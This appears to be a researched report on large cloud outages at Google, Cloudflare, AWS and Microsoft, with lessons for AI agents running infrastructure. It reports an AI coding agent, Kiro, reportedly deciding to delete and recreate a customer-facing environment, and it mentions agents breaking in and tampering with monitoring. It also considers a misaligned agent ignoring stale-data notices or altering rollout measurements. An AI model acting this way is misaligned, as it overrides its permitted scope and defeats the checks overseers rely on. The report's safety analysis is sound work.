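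The engineers also initially focused on the wrong product, because the first errors they saw were in Workers KV, a storage service that many of Cloudflare's other products use. They spent much of the first hour and a half trying to restore it. At 13:05 they had Workers KV bypass the failing proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped the system from producing new files at 14:24, and at 14:30 they sent an earlier, good file to all servers through the same fast distribution system that had spread the faulty one.

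Most traffic therefore failed for just over three hours, although Cloudflare later said about two hours and ten minutes. Some effects lasted until 17:06. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot checker, which had also failed. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel again until about 15:30. Cloudflare's debugging software also slowed the servers during the outage by collecting details about every error.

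The same evidence could have misled an AI agent into diagnosing an attack, and the agent might then have started blocking legitimate traffic.

### A second outage and the Code Orange programme

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, before it had finished its repairs from the November outage. It was changing how its firewall inspected requests to block attacks that exploited a serious new vulnerability in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Cloudflare applied this change through its gradual deployment system (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the new setting. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a separate system that updates every server within seconds.

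They did this with a kill switch, an emergency control for disabling faulty firewall rules. Cloudflare had often used it successfully, but never on the type of rule that ran the testing tool. On the older proxy, the switch skipped the rule as intended, but a later step failed because the rule had produced no result. The error had gone unnoticed for years. Customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic lost service for roughly 25 minutes.

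Google's red button, which ended an outage, and Cloudflare's kill switch, which started one, are the same kind of tool. An emergency control has to work quickly and everywhere, so an operator cannot slow it down like other changes. The operator can, however, test the control in advance on every type of rule and use it only in emergencies. Switching off the testing tool in December was not urgent.

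On 19 December, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme that took priority over all other work. The company explained that it had released software in stages, but not configuration. A new version of a program went first to Cloudflare's employees, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If measurements got worse, the system reversed the release automatically. A component called Quicksilver sent configuration changes to 90% of servers within seconds, whether they came from a customer adding a DNS record or from Cloudflare's own staff.

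Under the programme, Cloudflare planned to roll out configuration gradually, make its products cope better with faulty input and failures in other products, and give engineers emergency access that did not depend on the systems they were repairing. It expected to meet its main goals by the end of March 2026. The route leak from Miami in January and a larger outage in February both happened while this work was under way, and the programme helped to cause the February outage.

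### February 2026: a cleanup task that selected every prefix

Some of Cloudflare's customers own blocks of IP addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them. When a customer wanted to leave this service, Cloudflare staff removed the prefixes by hand. Code Orange aimed to replace risky manual steps with safe automation, so engineers wrote a task that would regularly look for prefixes awaiting deletion and remove them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the task began to remove the prefixes of customers who had not asked to leave.

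The task got its list from the Addressing API, Cloudflare's central record of the addresses on its network. Its request included the option "pending_delete", which should have limited the results to prefixes awaiting deletion, but the engineers had not given the option a value. The server ignored the option when it had no value, so it returned every customer prefix. The task had no other check on the list and began to delete them all.

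Engineers had merged the code on 5 February. It went live on 20 February at 17:46 UTC, and the task started ten minutes later. Changes to the Addressing API took effect across the network immediately, and Cloudflare's routers began to withdraw the prefixes through BGP. Other networks correctly applied the withdrawals, and the customers' services became unreachable.

Cloudflare noticed the problem at 18:13, when the website for its public DNS resolver began to show errors, though the resolver itself kept working. An engineer found the task and stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, roughly 25% of the 4,306 that Cloudflare announced for these customers. The rest stayed announced because the task worked through its list gradually and was stopped before it finished. Cloudflare had not designed the slow pace as a safeguard, and a faster program would have withdrawn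 more prefixes in the same 50 minutes.

Stopping the task did not restore the prefixes, and how to restore them depended on what the task had deleted. Besides the announcement of each prefix, Cloudflare stores service bindings, settings that link the addresses to the products a customer uses. The task had removed these bindings from some prefixes but not yet from others.

| What the task had removed | What the customer could do | How service returned |
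|---|---|---|
| The announcement only | Switch it back on in the control panel | Customers could do this from 19:19, and Cloudflare restored about 800 prefixes at around 20:20 |
| The announcement and some bindings | Restore some prefixes but not others | Partly through the control panel, partly through Cloudflare's engineers |
| The announcement and all bindings | Nothing | Cloudflare sent the settings to every server again, from 21:08 to 23:03 |

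About 300 prefixes could not be repaired through the control panel. Announcing them again would have brought traffic to servers that no longer had the settings to handle it, so engineers first had to recover the deleted settings. This was difficult because Cloudflare kept customers' choices and the live state of the network in the same database, and had no separate copy of the last working state that it could restore quickly. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours 7 minutes.

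An agent's mistakes will also vary in how hard they are to repair. If an agent withdraws a route, the operator can announce it again as soon as somebody notices, but if it deletes the settings behind the route, the repair depends on how good the backups are. An operator could make deletions easier to reverse by having the agent mark settings for later deletion, then keeping them until a person has confirmed that nobody needs them or enough time has passed without trouble.

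### Why valid-looking data got through

Cloudflare had reviewed and tested the cleanup code. The tests confirmed that the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix worked, but they did not cover a task that changed customers' data without a request from anyone. The test environment resembled the real one, but Tuber and Trumic report that its mock data was not realistic enough to reveal the error.

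Google's failure shows more clearly why testing a program does not guarantee that it will handle future data safely. The crash required both the faulty code and a record with blank fields. The code had been in every region for two weeks without causing a crash, and the older code would presumably have ignored the blank fields. Google had introduced the code gradually, but the record that first made it run arrived everywhere at once, so the staged rollout had never tested the faulty code.

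The companies also trusted data from their own systems. Programmers normally write code to check outside input, which may be malformed or malicious. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to check files it had generated itself in the same way. It later traced its November and December outages to code that assumed its input would always be valid.

A simple format check could have rejected Google's record for its blank fields and Cloudflare's feature file for its duplicates. It would not have caught the February error, because every entry on the list was a real prefix in the correct format. To catch it, the task would have had to compare the list with customers' actual requests or stop because the list was implausibly long.

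Microsoft had a similar problem on 23 July 2026, when Azure's West US region lost its connection to the outside world. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) puts the duration at 4 hours 57 minutes. *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) quotes the cause from Microsoft's review. Microsoft wanted to repair one optical device, but the software that identifies the equipment a repair will affect wrongly included every optical device on the links out of a data centre. A safety check should have confirmed that one of the data centre's two paths would stay open, but it examined each device separately and approved them all. Its designers had not expected a request that covered a whole data centre. Microsoft's systems then withdrew routes from many devices at once, and the automatic rollback failed because it needed the lost connection.

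| Incident | Faulty data | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2025 | Policy record with blank fields | Required fields, or a trial in one region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Feature file with duplicate entries | Duplicates, or a comparison with the previous file |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | List of real prefixes that nobody had asked to delete | Comparison with customers' requests, or a limit on the number |
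| Microsoft, July 2026 | Repair order for far too many devices | Combined effect on both paths |

Operators may overlook this weakness when they give AI agents permission to edit a quota or a list, because that seems more modest than permission to release software. In June 2025 a single quota record caused an outage at Google after the faulty program had run for two weeks without one. A mistaken agent could write such a record in the correct format. An agent doing the job of Cloudflare's cleanup task might have noticed, as the task could not, that thousands of prefixes were apparently due for deletion on the same day. It might equally have trusted the official database and deleted them. A fixed limit on the number of deletions would work whether or not the agent noticed the problem.

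### What Cloudflare has changed since

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete, a few weeks after the original target. The programme's main product is Snapstone, a system that packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them if measurements worsen. Teams can use it for data files like the one that failed in November and for switches like the one that failed in December.

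Cloudflare has also changed how its products handle faulty data. Where possible they now fail stale, meaning they keep using the last configuration that worked. If none is available, a product either lets traffic through with fewer features or blocks it, depending on which is safer. Given a file like the one in November, the bot module would reject it and keep using the old version, or let traffic through if it had no old version.

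An incident at Microsoft gives some evidence that falling back on old settings works. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how, on 30 September, an overloaded control plane left some network gateways without their configuration after a restart. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways loaded the last good copy they had stored and reconnected. They were all back by 22:36 UTC, more than three and a half hours before Microsoft fully repaired the control plane.

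Cloudflare built backup ways of authorising staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April. It has also begun to run separate copies of its systems for different groups of customers. Each update to the service that runs customers' own programs, for example, goes first to the copy for free customers. Even with these gradual releases, Cloudflare deployed changes to that service more than 50 times in one week.

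Cloudflare has written its engineering rules in a collection called the Codex, and AI reviewers compare all new code with them. If a reviewer finds a possible violation, a person has to look at the change. One rule bans the programming shortcut that made the proxy stop in November. The company says the rules would have blocked the code behind the November and December outages before release. This is plausible for errors that follow a recognisable pattern. The February request involved a mismatch between two programs that could each look reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have had to examine them together.

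Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented the two outages in 2025, but does not say this about the February outage. After that outage it promised further changes, including stored copies of working settings and a circuit breaker for unusually fast or broad withdrawals. The May announcement does not say whether these are finished. It says that internal configuration changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases", whereas the original goal covered all production systems. Snapstone protects a type of configuration only after a team has recognised it as risky and added it.

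Gradual releases depend on the measurements used to decide whether they should continue. On 2 February 2026, Microsoft wrongly blocked access to files that new virtual machines needed while applying a security policy region by region. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that a defect in the health assessment let the error spread quickly through many regions.

A rollout confined to one region can still do serious damage there. Google Cloud reported that a load-balancing update on 8 October 2026 overloaded part of its storage service in us-central1. Customers had trouble saving files for more than 18 hours over two days, partly because engineers had not completely undone a related change. Other regions were unaffected. Google now plans to test such updates in smaller regions first. The storage service is separate from Service Control, so the incident is weak evidence about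 whether Google has kept its 2025 promises.

A system like Snapstone could also stop an AI agent's harmful changes if the damage shows up in the measurements and the agent can't alter those measurements or choose a faster way to make the change. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers made the second change through an instant system because the change seemed harmless, even though they were using a gradual system that same morning.

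## Google 2019 and Amazon 2025: automated systems that failed in combination

Each outage at Google and Cloudflare in 2025 and 2026 began with one bad record, file, list or setting. Two other large outages happened when automated actions that were usually harmless on their own combined. On 2 June 2019, Google's maintenance software stopped the programs that control its network in several locations at once. On 19 October 2025, two copies of an Amazon program working on the same DNS records left one record empty, and the recovery overloaded other systems for much of the next day.

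### Google, June 2019: maintenance that reached too far

Google divides the machines in each data centre into clusters, each with its own management software. Before maintenance, automation moves programs to other machines, or stops them and restarts them afterwards. Google Cloud (2019) traced the outage to two wrong settings, both normally harmless, and a bug. One setting told the automation to stop the network control programs during maintenance. The other made the clusters running those programs eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the automation stop several clusters at once, even in different locations.

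Maintenance began at one location at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time. Google relied on "fail static", its term for a form of static stability in which routers keep working from their last known state without the control plane. Google says this worked for several minutes, but it also says users were first affected between 11:47 and 11:49. The network then withdrew the BGP routes between the affected locations, and traffic congested the remaining links. Four cloud regions became unreachable, and others lost packets.

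Engineers received an alert within two minutes but didn't find the cause and halt the automation until 13:01, partly because their tools shared the congested network with other traffic. The control programs had lost their configuration when they stopped, so engineers had to rebuild it. They began distributing the new configuration at 14:03, and full service returned at 16:10. The outage lasted nearly four and a half hours, more than three of them after Google knew the cause.

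Google promised to store the configuration permanently and to let routers run longer without the control plane. It also planned to make the cluster software reject any request to stop several locations at once, no matter where the request came from.

### Amazon's DNS Planner and its three Enactors

The Amazon outage began in DynamoDB, a database that AWS sells to customers and also uses for many of its own services. In the Northern Virginia region, most programs reached it through the name dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com. This name pointed to hundreds of load balancers, which distribute incoming requests across servers. AWS adds capacity and routes around failures so often that it relies on software to keep the name's DNS records current.

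AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that did this. The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan listing which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. The DNS Enactor applied the plan through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS ran an independent Enactor in each of three Availability Zones (separate groups of data centres within a region) so that updates could continue if one zone failed. All three did the same work, and it normally didn't matter which finished first.

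Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained in a talk how the Enactors avoided interfering with one another, according to an automatic transcript that Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. DynamoDB had several endpoints, the names customers could connect to. Before changing an endpoint, an Enactor had to take that endpoint's lock, a DNS text record that named the current holder. If the lock was taken, the Enactor waited and tried again. Other AWS services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors could not depend on DynamoDB because they might be needed to repair it.

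The lock prevented two Enactors from changing the same endpoint at once, but it did not prevent one from installing an outdated plan. To prevent that, each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one already in effect. It checked only once, before starting on the list of endpoints, no matter how long the work took.

### How an old plan emptied the record

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two processes act. The one in the Enactors could occur only if one of them was delayed for an unusually long time. AWS's written report mentioned the delay but didn't explain it, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* asked why one Enactor had slowed down. Howard later answered that the Enactor had failed to get the lock several times in a row and had waited after each failure. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing new plans, and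 the other Enactors kept applying them.

The table follows the sequence with the invented plan numbers that Howard used in his talk.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Other Enactors | Plan behind the DynamoDB name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the current one, then waits for locks | Continue with newer plans | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Still waiting | One applies plan 145 to every endpoint and starts deleting old plans | 145 |
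| 3 | Gets the lock and installs plan 110 | Cleanup continues | 110 |
| 4 | | Cleanup deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |
| 5 | | Try to install newer plans and fail | None |

Each plan had its own set of DNS records, and the public name pointed to the set in use. When the cleanup deleted the old plan, every address behind the name disappeared at once. A lookup then returned neither an address nor an error. Route 53 worked normally throughout.

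The designers had expected that an Enactor might sometimes install a slightly outdated plan, which the next update would replace, but not one old enough for the cleanup to delete. The Enactors were constantly installing new plans, so the name should still have been empty only briefly. But each update also had to save a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that engineers could return to it if necessary. The Enactors' code could not save the pointer if that plan no longer existed. Route 53 applied either all the changes in a batch or none, so this failure also blocked the new addresses.

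Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage, all of which AWS had added for reliability: several Enactors, locks, the cleanup, all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. Without the saved pointer, for example, the next update would soon have repaired the record, but engineers would have had no quick way to roll back a bad plan. A remedy with fewer drawbacks would have been for each Enactor to repeat the version check at every endpoint while holding that endpoint's lock. The delayed Enactor would then have found plan 145 in place and abandoned its own.

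Howard estimated that a test could run a million times without producing the unlucky order, so ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal the race. After the outage, AWS built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that lets a program check every possible sequence of steps. Using the model, AWS found that the original design had been correct and that small later changes had introduced the race. Modelling the system at the start would therefore have revealed the race only if AWS had kept comparing the model with the code.

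An AI assistant, Amazon Q, helped the engineers build the model and compare it with the software in use. It also searched megabytes of logs and found the first failure at 6:49:33 UTC, although the outage had begun at 6:48. That failure was an effect of the fault, not its cause. The result still helped the engineers, who knew enough about the system to look at what had happened just before it.

### Restoring DynamoDB

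The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS by 12:38 a.m. The responsible team had received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. The plans also had long random identifiers, which suited machines but were hard for tired engineers to tell apart.

Many of the team's repair tools worked through the Enactor, the component that had failed. The engineers had practised for a halt in DNS updates, but had assumed they could still use an Enactor. By 1:15 a.m. they had reconnected some internal services and repaired important tools, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the DNS records by hand. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 a.m. because their resolvers had stored the empty answer.

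AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every other region, because the same race could have happened there. It finished at 5:38 a.m. Existing DNS records stayed in place, and DynamoDB could run without adding capacity quickly. AWS had a corrected version running worldwide by 28 October.

### Twelve more hours of disruption

AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, 11 hours and 55 minutes after it restored DNS. More than four-fifths of the disruption therefore came after the original fault was fixed. The later disruption was only partial, since DynamoDB was working again and virtual servers started before the outage kept running. The main problem was starting new servers and connecting them to the network.

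Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual servers that run on physical machines. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a temporary lease on each machine and renews it by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and EC2 does not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. Customers therefore received errors about insufficient capacity although the machines were working.

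When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they could finish, and the manager queued more. It was busy but making no progress, a condition called congestive collapse. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. The manager had renewed all the leases by 5:28.

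New virtual servers could then start, but they could not communicate until another program, Network Manager, sent out their network settings. It had built up a large backlog overnight, and by 6:21 a.m. it was falling behind. Some new servers therefore ran without a working network connection until the delays ended at 10:36.

These servers then disrupted the health checks for Amazon's load balancers. The checking system had put new servers into service before their network settings arrived, so checks could fail even when the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. Results alternated between failure and success, and each change removed equipment from DNS or returned it. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed capacity in whole Availability Zones. Some customers' remaining servers could not carry their load.

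Engineers disabled the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which put all the healthy equipment back into service. AWS says this resolved the connection errors, although it lists the load-balancer problems as lasting until 2:09 p.m., when it switched the failover back on.

| Stage | Time on 20 October, Pacific time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB name without addresses | 11:48 p.m. the previous evening to 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restored the records |
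| Collapse of lease renewal | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Limits on incoming work and restarts |
| Backlog of network settings | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Reduced load while the backlog cleared |
| Load-balancer errors | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Mainly the end of automatic failover at 9:36 |
| Limits on starting virtual servers | Until 1:50 p.m. | Engineers relaxed them gradually from 11:23 a.m. |
| Remaining container services | Until 2:20 p.m. | Recovery of EC2 |

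Other automated systems prolonged the effects. From 7:04 a.m., software shut down some of the internal servers of Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, after health checks failed. Lambda could not easily replace them while EC2 was impaired. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. The new machines could not start, and the unfinished replacements made the affected databases unavailable. Operators restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 26 hours after the DNS repair.

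AWS's support site failed for another reason. It moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account system if that system stopped responding. But the account system returned invalid responses, and the site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure is an overload that persists after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson, Aghayev and two colleagues, introduced the term for computer systems. Aleksey Charapko, one of the four, compares such a system to a cereal box standing upright. A small jolt can knock the box over, but setting it up again takes more effort.

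*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that gets no answer within 5 seconds tries again, up to five times. For ten minutes the load rises to 15 requests a second, and a queue of 150 requests builds up. The load then returns to 5 requests a second.

The server does not recover, because a request that joins the full queue waits 150 / 10 = 15 seconds, and by then its client has given up. The server spends its time on abandoned requests while the clients send new copies. If clients retry each request five times, 5 requests a second can grow to 30, three times the server's capacity. In a simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, the server had still not recovered 30 minutes after the surge. When they limited the queue to 35 requests, the longest wait was about 3.5 seconds,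 and the server recovered. The longer queue caused the lasting failure, even though it turned away fewer requests.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) point out that operators often accept this danger for efficiency. Their example is a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. Huang and colleagues call this system vulnerable, although it works well until the cache fails.

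"Metastable Failures in the Wild" examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the study were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers recovered from over 55% of them by deliberately reducing the load. The reports were often vague, so classifying the failures took some judgement, and milder failures may never have led to a public report.

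Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, define a metastable failure as a self-sustaining congestive collapse. The collapse of lease renewal at AWS fits this definition closely. The trigger, the loss of DynamoDB, ended at 2:25 a.m., but repeated attempts kept the manager overloaded for nearly two more hours, until engineers reduced its work and emptied the queues. AWS does not call the collapse metastable in its report. Three days after the outage, Charapko said in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* (Payette, 2025) that he would not be surprised if it had been at least partly metastable.

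Other parts of the two outages fit less well. Amazon's DNS record stayed empty until people repaired it, but no overload kept it empty. Google's links were congested because much of the network's capacity was missing, and the congestion ended as that capacity returned.

The alternating health checks are harder to classify. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that metastability does not always appear as overload. It describes a large gaming platform where a manager program put servers to sleep if they failed to report on time, and woke others to replace them. After several servers crashed, the rest were too busy to report. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake and were then overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

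Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to parts whose self-stabilising actions disturb one another. To prevent this, they propose a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake, and prove that it recovers under stated assumptions about delays and crashes.

At AWS, removals also reduced capacity and added work for the system that ordered them. But the delays in network settings that first made the checks fail lasted until 10:36 a.m., an hour after engineers had disabled the failover. The alternation might have stopped on its own once the settings arrived, so the evidence does not show that it was metastable. AWS later planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in a failover.

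### Several AI agents working on the same systems

No AI agent made the changes that caused either outage, but the Enactors resemble a group of agents in that each acted on information that another could make outdated. *S-Bus* (2026) precisely defines this kind of race between agents. Two agents read the same version of some shared data, each prepares a change, and both save their changes as if that version were still current, without rereading the data after the first save.

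The Enactor's check became outdated only after the Enactor failed to get the lock an unusual number of times, but AI agents routinely have a delay between checking a system and acting on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a language model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it, while the action itself takes milliseconds. While the model reasons, other agents can change the shared system several times.

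Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured an example on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Another had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a small share of real traffic. The sequence took a few seconds:

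1. The repair agent listed the services, before the canary existed.
2. The second agent read which version its service was using, which was still the faulty one.
3. It created the canary with that version.
4. The repair agent corrected the services on its list, which did not include the canary.

Both agents reported success, and the faulty version remained in the canary, ready to receive traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the correct version. Lyu and colleagues argue that a more capable model would have done the same, because each step was correct when the agent took it. Giving each agent its own objects to edit would not have helped either, because the two never changed the same object.

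Across ten pairs of tasks like this one, agents without coordination reached a correct result in 13% of trials. The researchers chose the pairs to produce conflicts, so this figure does not show how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary work.

Agents may also not know what other agents are trying to do. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent wants to delete a virtual server permanently, while another wants to delete it and create a replacement. If the replacing agent deletes the server first, the other agent gets an error and retries until it succeeds, destroying the replacement. The error message contains no information about the replacing agent's plan. The outcome depends on timing, and neither agent learns that there is a disagreement for a person to settle.

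All three Enactors took their plans from the same Planner, so an outdated update was usually harmless because the next one would replace it. Agents with different tasks can conflict in more ways, and if one overwrites another's work, a later update may not restore it.

Agents could also worsen an overload by attempting repairs that add load. An agent that saw thousands of expired leases at 3 a.m. on 20 October might reasonably have requested more renewals, which would have lengthened the queue. The repair that worked was to accept less work and discard what was waiting. Agents investigating the failure would also have sent queries to systems that were already overloaded. Customers' agents could add more load by repeatedly testing whether a service had returned, and the provider would have no direct control over them. Charapko advises human users to avoid checking failed apps too often during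 a recovery.

AWS's three Enactors protected it against the loss of a machine, but all three ran the same faulty code. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) mathematically models a group of software agents that can change and deploy code. In the model, a bad update to the language model they share harms the whole group, and adding agents does not reduce the damage. Removing the permission for destructive actions, or limiting it to some of the agents, does reduce it.

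AI agents have a partial advantage over the Enactors because they can reconsider if they learn that something has changed. An Enactor could not recognise that its plan was suspiciously old. Lyu and colleagues built a system that notifies an agent when another agent changes data it has read. In the canary example, the second agent looked again, saw that the version was different, and corrected the canary without starting over. Agents using an inexpensive model misjudged such a notice in only 5 of 100 trials.

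However, AWS was able to model the Enactors' fixed code, find the race condition and deploy a correction within about a week. An agent's next action is much harder to predict, so an operator could not check every possible sequence of actions in the same way. The operator could still model the locks and version checks around the agents, as long as these do not depend on the agents' judgement.

Such protections slow agents more than ordinary programs. Database software holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, pairs of agents using conventional locking were only 4% faster than when they ran one after the other. The agents often blocked each other, and one had to abandon its work. With notifications, they were about 1.4 times as fast as in sequence. For changes to routing or DNS, that gain seems too small to justify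 even a few wrong results in a hundred, so it would usually be better to let one agent finish before the next begins.

The difference matters more if one of the agents is misaligned, because that agent could ignore a notice that its change was out of date. If the system that applies the changes compares versions itself and rejects outdated changes, the agent's response does not matter. That check would still accept a harmful change based on current information.

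## Outages attributed to AI agents: what is documented

According to published accounts, the outages at Google, Amazon and Cloudflare resulted from faults in ordinary software and errors by the engineers who ran it. Since early 2026, news reports have also blamed AI agents for outages. The evidence supports this only for a few small incidents, and no public account appears to show an agent causing a BGP outage. The most serious documented misconduct by agents involved break-ins and tampering with monitoring rather than outages.

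The table lists the agent's role in each case as established if the operator or a first-hand witness confirms it, disputed if the people involved disagree about it, and unsupported if nobody has published evidence that an agent took part.

| Case | Damage | Agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coding agent Kiro, December 2025 | One billing tool in one cloud region | Involvement established, blame disputed |
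| Amazon's online shop, March 2026 | Several outages, one of nearly six hours | Established as bad advice in one incident, disputed as a wider trend |
| Scan of the hobby network DN42, May 2026 | A cloud bill of $6,531.30 | Established |
| Break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unauthorised access | Established |
| Microsoft 365 and US air traffic control, November 2026 | Email disrupted for about a day, departures halted for nearly five hours | Unsupported |
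| US banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), November 2026 | Delayed payments, an internal network down | Unsupported, though AI probably had an indirect effect |

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both sells and uses, had played a part in an AWS outage two months earlier. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

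Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was user error, not AI. The company and the newspaper's sources describe the event as follows.

| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system used by customers | AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What the agent did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied in its published statements |
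| Why the change went through | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Other AI incidents at AWS | One more, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer | None |

Both sides accept that a cost-management service failed in December while engineers were using Kiro, and that access permissions were too broad. Amazon concedes that the tool was involved but called this a coincidence. The affected region was in mainland China, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

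Accounts of the other incident differ more sharply. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon at first said that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS. Amazon has not said in its published replies what the agent did.

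After the December outage, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It also trained staff and added other safeguards that it has not described.

### The tool or its permissions

Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool, or by hand. A narrower role could have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent had decided. But if the Financial Times's sources are right, the agent also made a poor choice, and an engineer with the same role might have known better than to delete something customers were using. In that case, the outage needed both the choice and the loose access, just as Cloudflare's outage in February 2026 needed both a faulty request and the lack of a limit on deletions.

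The Decoder questions Amazon's explanation because the company added the safeguards only afterwards. The timing is weak evidence against that explanation, because peer review is a sensible response to either kind of mistake.

One outage cannot show whether mistakes are more common with AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that they were, but published no figures. To test this, Amazon would have to compare how often changes by agents and by engineers cause incidents, for tasks of similar difficulty.

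Amazon has also not explained how the deletion got past Kiro's normal settings. The company says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it may take. So either somebody had allowed this action in advance, which means the setting was too permissive, or somebody approved it when asked, probably without understanding what the agent was about to do. Peer review helps in either case only if the reviewer understands the change better than the first engineer did.

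The size of the outage depended on which systems the role could access. An agent that deleted and recreated a set of DNS records or routing policies would make a similar mistake, but far more services would depend on the result.

### Amazon's review of AI-assisted changes

Amazon's online shop had a series of failures in early March 2026. During one, which lasted nearly six hours, customers could not complete purchases or see prices. The company's retail engineers met on 10 March to discuss the failures. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, good practice and safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully established.

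The reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The Financial Times also reported a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

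Amazon disputed much of this. It said that the meeting was a routine weekly review, that engineers using AI tools faced no new approval requirements, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* notes that the company's second public rebuttal came on 11 March, three weeks after the one about Kiro. In it, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

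These statements conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers a few outages within about a week, while the briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier incidents even if they had little to do with those in March. Without a list of the incidents, outsiders can't check either claim. Job cuts are another possible explanation. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, but the company denied that the cuts had caused more outages.

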